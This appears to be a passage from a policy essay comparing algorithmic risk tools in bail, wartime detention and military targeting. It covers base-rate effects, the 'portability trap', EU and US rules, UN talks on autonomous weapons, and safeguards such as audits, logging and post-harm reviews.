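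Armies may have reached this point by a different route than she expected. She had found no evidence that the American military was studying police algorithms, and Maven and Lavender seem to have grown out of image analysis and signals intelligence, not bail scores. She was also optimistic that the military would insist on software whose recommendations could be explained. The military has since added language models to Maven, and even their makers cannot fully explain why they give a particular answer.

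### Wartime detention

Military detention falls between bail and targeting. Like a bail judge, an army must predict what a detainee will do if released, but it must do so during a conflict and often in a foreign country.

The law calls for a prediction of danger in only some wartime detentions. An army may hold prisoners of war until active hostilities end, even if they pose no threat. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying power may intern a civilian only for "imperative reasons of security". It must allow the civilian to appeal and should review the case every six months if possible. The treaties on conflicts with armed groups require no such reviews, but the United States set up its own in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantanamo.

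A review board has to judge whether a detainee is likely to attack its forces, how committed he is to his group, and whether his family would hold him back or urge him on. Deeks expects software to be of little help with these judgments early in a war, when an army knows almost nothing about the group it is fighting. Later, the army has records of the people it captured and of what some of them did after release. She thinks such records from the tens of thousands of people American forces held in Iraq might have improved decisions about whom to free.

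It would be difficult to record whether released detainees return to fighting. Bail tools are trained on rearrest data, which is flawed but exists, whereas nobody keeps a register of men who go home and rejoin a militia. American intelligence reports on former Guantanamo detainees separate those "confirmed" to have returned to militant activity from those "suspected" of it, and one unverified source can be enough for suspicion. Roughly one in six of those released are confirmed cases, and nearly one in three are either confirmed or suspected. A tool trained to count both categories as returns would estimate almost twice the risk for the same group of men.

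The prediction also has to match the legal standard. Software that flags anyone who poses even what Deeks calls a "scintilla of a threat" does not help a board that may detain people only for imperative reasons.

A judge told Deeks that such tools are unfair because they rely on what other people have done. The objection has more legal force in military detention, because the law of war allows security detention only for a person's own activities and forbids it as collective punishment. Deeks gives the usual reply that judges generalise too, and adds that the software might recommend release. She suggests that an army could free everyone with a low threat score unless an official made a compelling case for holding them. This would be the least objectionable use of the statistics. But Kentucky had a similar default for bail, and its judges overrode it so often that the release rate barely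 rose, so an army would have to enforce the default.

The closest documented case of mass algorithmic detention is a police operation outside any war. In one week of June 2017, a Chinese system that pools surveillance data flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps, according to Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. No independent court reviewed the flags before people were sent to the camps. Periodic review is supposed to prevent detention based on a flag alone, but it can do so only if the reviewers look at other evidence.

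### The portability trap

Even a good bail tool could mislead a detention board. Deeks warns of a "portability trap", a term she takes from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors. The trap is moving a tool to a new social setting without understanding how the change can make its results wrong or harmful.

The same fact can mean different things in criminal courts and in war. Owning a gun may be informative about a defendant in one country, but it reveals little about a man in Yemen or rural Afghanistan, where many men carry weapons. The labels can also differ in quality. A conviction follows a trial or a guilty plea, and even an arrest requires probable cause, while an army may label someone a "threat" on an informant's word.

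The share of a tool's flags that are right also depends on the base rate, which can change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool flags 70% of the detainees who would return to fighting and 20% of those who would not. An army holds 1,000 people, of whom 300 would return. The tool flags 210 of them and 140 people who would not, so 60% of its flags are right. After a ceasefire, only 50 in a similar group of 1,000 would return. The same tool, with the same flagging rates, now flags 35 of them and 190 people who would not, so only about 16% of its flags are right.

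This can also happen without a ceasefire. Deeks notes that between 2004 and 2008 American forces in Iraq were fighting both al-Qaeda, which was permanently hostile, and Shiite militias, some of which fought the Americans only when it suited them. A tool trained on data about one group could have made wrong predictions about the other, even in the same city.

Her most concrete example comes from air defence. By her account, the American military developed a program to fire on anything in the upper atmosphere, where it could reasonably presume every object was hostile. It later used the program at lower altitudes, where that presumption was unsafe because friendly aircraft also fly there, and shot down two of them. She appears to be describing the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

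Police and courts, like armies, sometimes use tools for purposes they were not designed for. Chicago's police searched for suspects in a list designed to find likely victims, and judges in Wisconsin use a tool designed mainly for corrections staff. In *Ewert*, Canada's Supreme Court enforced a duty to investigate whether such tools are valid for the people they are used on. The same duty would be a reasonable remedy in war, though an army would have to investigate again whenever the war changes.

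### Courts, detention and targeting compared

| | Bail and sentencing | Wartime detention | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal question | What will he do if released? For a sentence, mainly what did he do? | Does security still require holding him? | Is this a lawful target now, and would the civilian harm be excessive? |
| Evidence available | Criminal records, police reports, testimony | Capture reports, informants, interrogations, conduct in custody | Drone video, phone data, intercepted calls, older databases |
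| Time | Minutes for bail, often weeks for a sentence | Months between reviews | Seconds to months |
| Chance to answer | A hearing, usually with a lawyer | An appeal or review, often without seeing the evidence | None before the attack |
| Correction of errors | Release, appeal or a new sentence | Release at the next review | Only before the attack |
| Opponent who deceives the tool | Rarely; most inputs are official records | Sometimes; detainees and informants can lie | Constantly; enemies hide, use decoys and change their habits |
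| Independent study | Often possible from court records | Possible in principle, but the records are mostly secret | Very little, and often nobody establishes who died |

Military detention resembles a bail decision in most respects. A review board has time to call witnesses, and it can correct a mistake by releasing the detainee. Detention falls short mainly in the chance it gives detainees to answer the case against them, because the Fourth Geneva Convention gives internees an appeal but does not expressly require the army to tell them why it considers them a threat.

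Deception distinguishes targeting from bail more than speed does. A defendant who knows how the Public Safety Assessment works can lower his future scores by turning up for hearings and staying out of trouble, which is what the court wants. A fighter who knows how a targeting tool works can leave his phone with a taxi driver, so that the tool rates him as less dangerous and the driver as more dangerous. A targeting tool that did well on last year's data may therefore fail because the enemy has adapted, whereas a bail score usually becomes outdated more slowly.

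### Rules for police and courts

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but the main ones do not apply yet. Its high-risk category includes tools that police use to assess whether someone will offend or reoffend, and software that helps judges apply the law to facts. Developers will have to manage risks, check training data, test accuracy, keep technical records and design the tools so that a person can oversee them. Police and courts will have to keep the tools' logs for at least six months. Someone who suffers a serious adverse decision can ask what part the tool played in it, with some exceptions.

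These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of tools. Until then, the ban on predicting crime solely from profiling is the Act's main limit on risk scores. Even after that, developers of most of these tools will assess their own compliance. It is unclear whether a short points table would count as "AI" under the Act, so the simplest scores might not be covered.

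The United States has no general law on risk scores in state courts, but some states have rules stricter than Europe's. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and records behind pretrial tools to the public and lets defendants see how the tool calculated their scores. It also bars anyone from using trade secrets to block disclosure in a criminal case. A California law from the same year requires pretrial agencies to retest their tools at least every three years and publish information about the results. Wisconsin relies on the warnings from the *Loomis* case.

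Congress requires the Justice Department to publish a new validation each year of PATTERN, the tool federal prisons use to predict reoffending. The department's 2021 review found that some of the tool's scales overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners. The requirement made the agency that uses the tool disclose this problem, though it did not prevent it.

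### Rules for war

None of this applies on the battlefield, because the AI Act excludes systems that armies use exclusively for military purposes. Its preamble clarifies that a military system comes under the Act if a police force starts using it. Deeks thought that tools might well pass from military to police use too.

US Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, from 2023, requires rigorous testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But it applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It therefore doesn't require software that lists 1,000 targets for piloted aircraft to get the senior approvals it may require for a missile that chooses its own target. The House defence bill aims to narrow this gap by extending the directive to mission planning.

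In June 2026 the United Nations held informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general, and decision support received specific attention. Human Rights Watch urged governments to develop common practices for testing, audits, reporting and review after attacks, but informal exchanges cannot bind anyone. In October the United States said that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of international rules now look to a summit in Nairobi in April 2027. The UN's disarmament research institute is also drawing up voluntary guidelines for companies, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026).

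Formal negotiations have focused on autonomous weapons. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for talks on rules, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But the November review conference on conventional weapons required consensus among 128 parties, so any one of them could block an agreement. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

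Under the resulting two-year mandate, the expert group is only to "elaborate" a possible accord (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026), but it may still recommend a binding protocol (Anews).

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a binding protocol, but even that would cover only autonomous weapons, so it would probably leave out Lavender and most other tools that armies use to find targets. A treaty that also covered cases where an officer approves a name as a target in 20 seconds would need a standard for human judgement, which is much harder to agree on than a definition of a weapon.

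### Which safeguards would survive secrecy and combat

Armies could adopt safeguards that already exist in some form for civilian tools: independent audits, published error rates, logs of overrides and a review after each case of harm. The usual objections are that secrecy or the pace of combat makes these safeguards impossible.

Independent auditors can examine secret tools if the government gives them security clearance. Combat is a greater obstacle than secrecy, because auditors can rarely establish whether a man whom reviewers rejected as a target was a fighter. They could still test a tool on buildings, vehicles and old target files where the answer is known. Audits also go out of date when a tool changes. The Pentagon replaced the language model in Maven in 2026, and even a perfect audit of the old model would have revealed little about its successors.

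Armies could also publish an overall error rate without helping an enemy much. The Obama administration set a partial precedent in 2016, when it published its estimate that strikes outside active war zones had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants since 2009. Outside groups put the number much higher, but they now had an official figure to dispute. President Trump ended the practice in 2019 by revoking the requirement for annual figures. For tools that flag people, the bigger obstacle to publishing an error rate is that armies often do not identify the dead.

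Logging is the safeguard that carries over best to war, because software can automatically record who approved a target, how long they reviewed it and which other sources they opened. The log can stay classified as long as inspectors can read it. A log could have shown whether AI helped select the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. However, it cannot show whether someone was right to override the software.

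A review after each harm is the hardest practice to carry over from criminal courts to war. Investigators often cannot reach a site in enemy territory, and the army may not learn that it killed anyone. The workload is a weaker excuse for not reviewing. If 50 strikes on the first day of a campaign harmed civilians and each review took two people two weeks, the reviews would take 1,000 working days, or about a month for a staff of 50. An army that can hit 1,000 targets in a day can staff that work. It could start with satellite images and reports from outside groups, as journalists did after Minab, and visit the site if it later gains access.

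The pace of combat does not always excuse skipping precautions either. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot plead lack of time if it adopted a faster method that left less time to check targets. The argument is less convincing when a rocket launcher is about to fire, because the enemy sets the pace. There may then be no time for a review before the attack, but the army can still keep a log and investigate afterwards.
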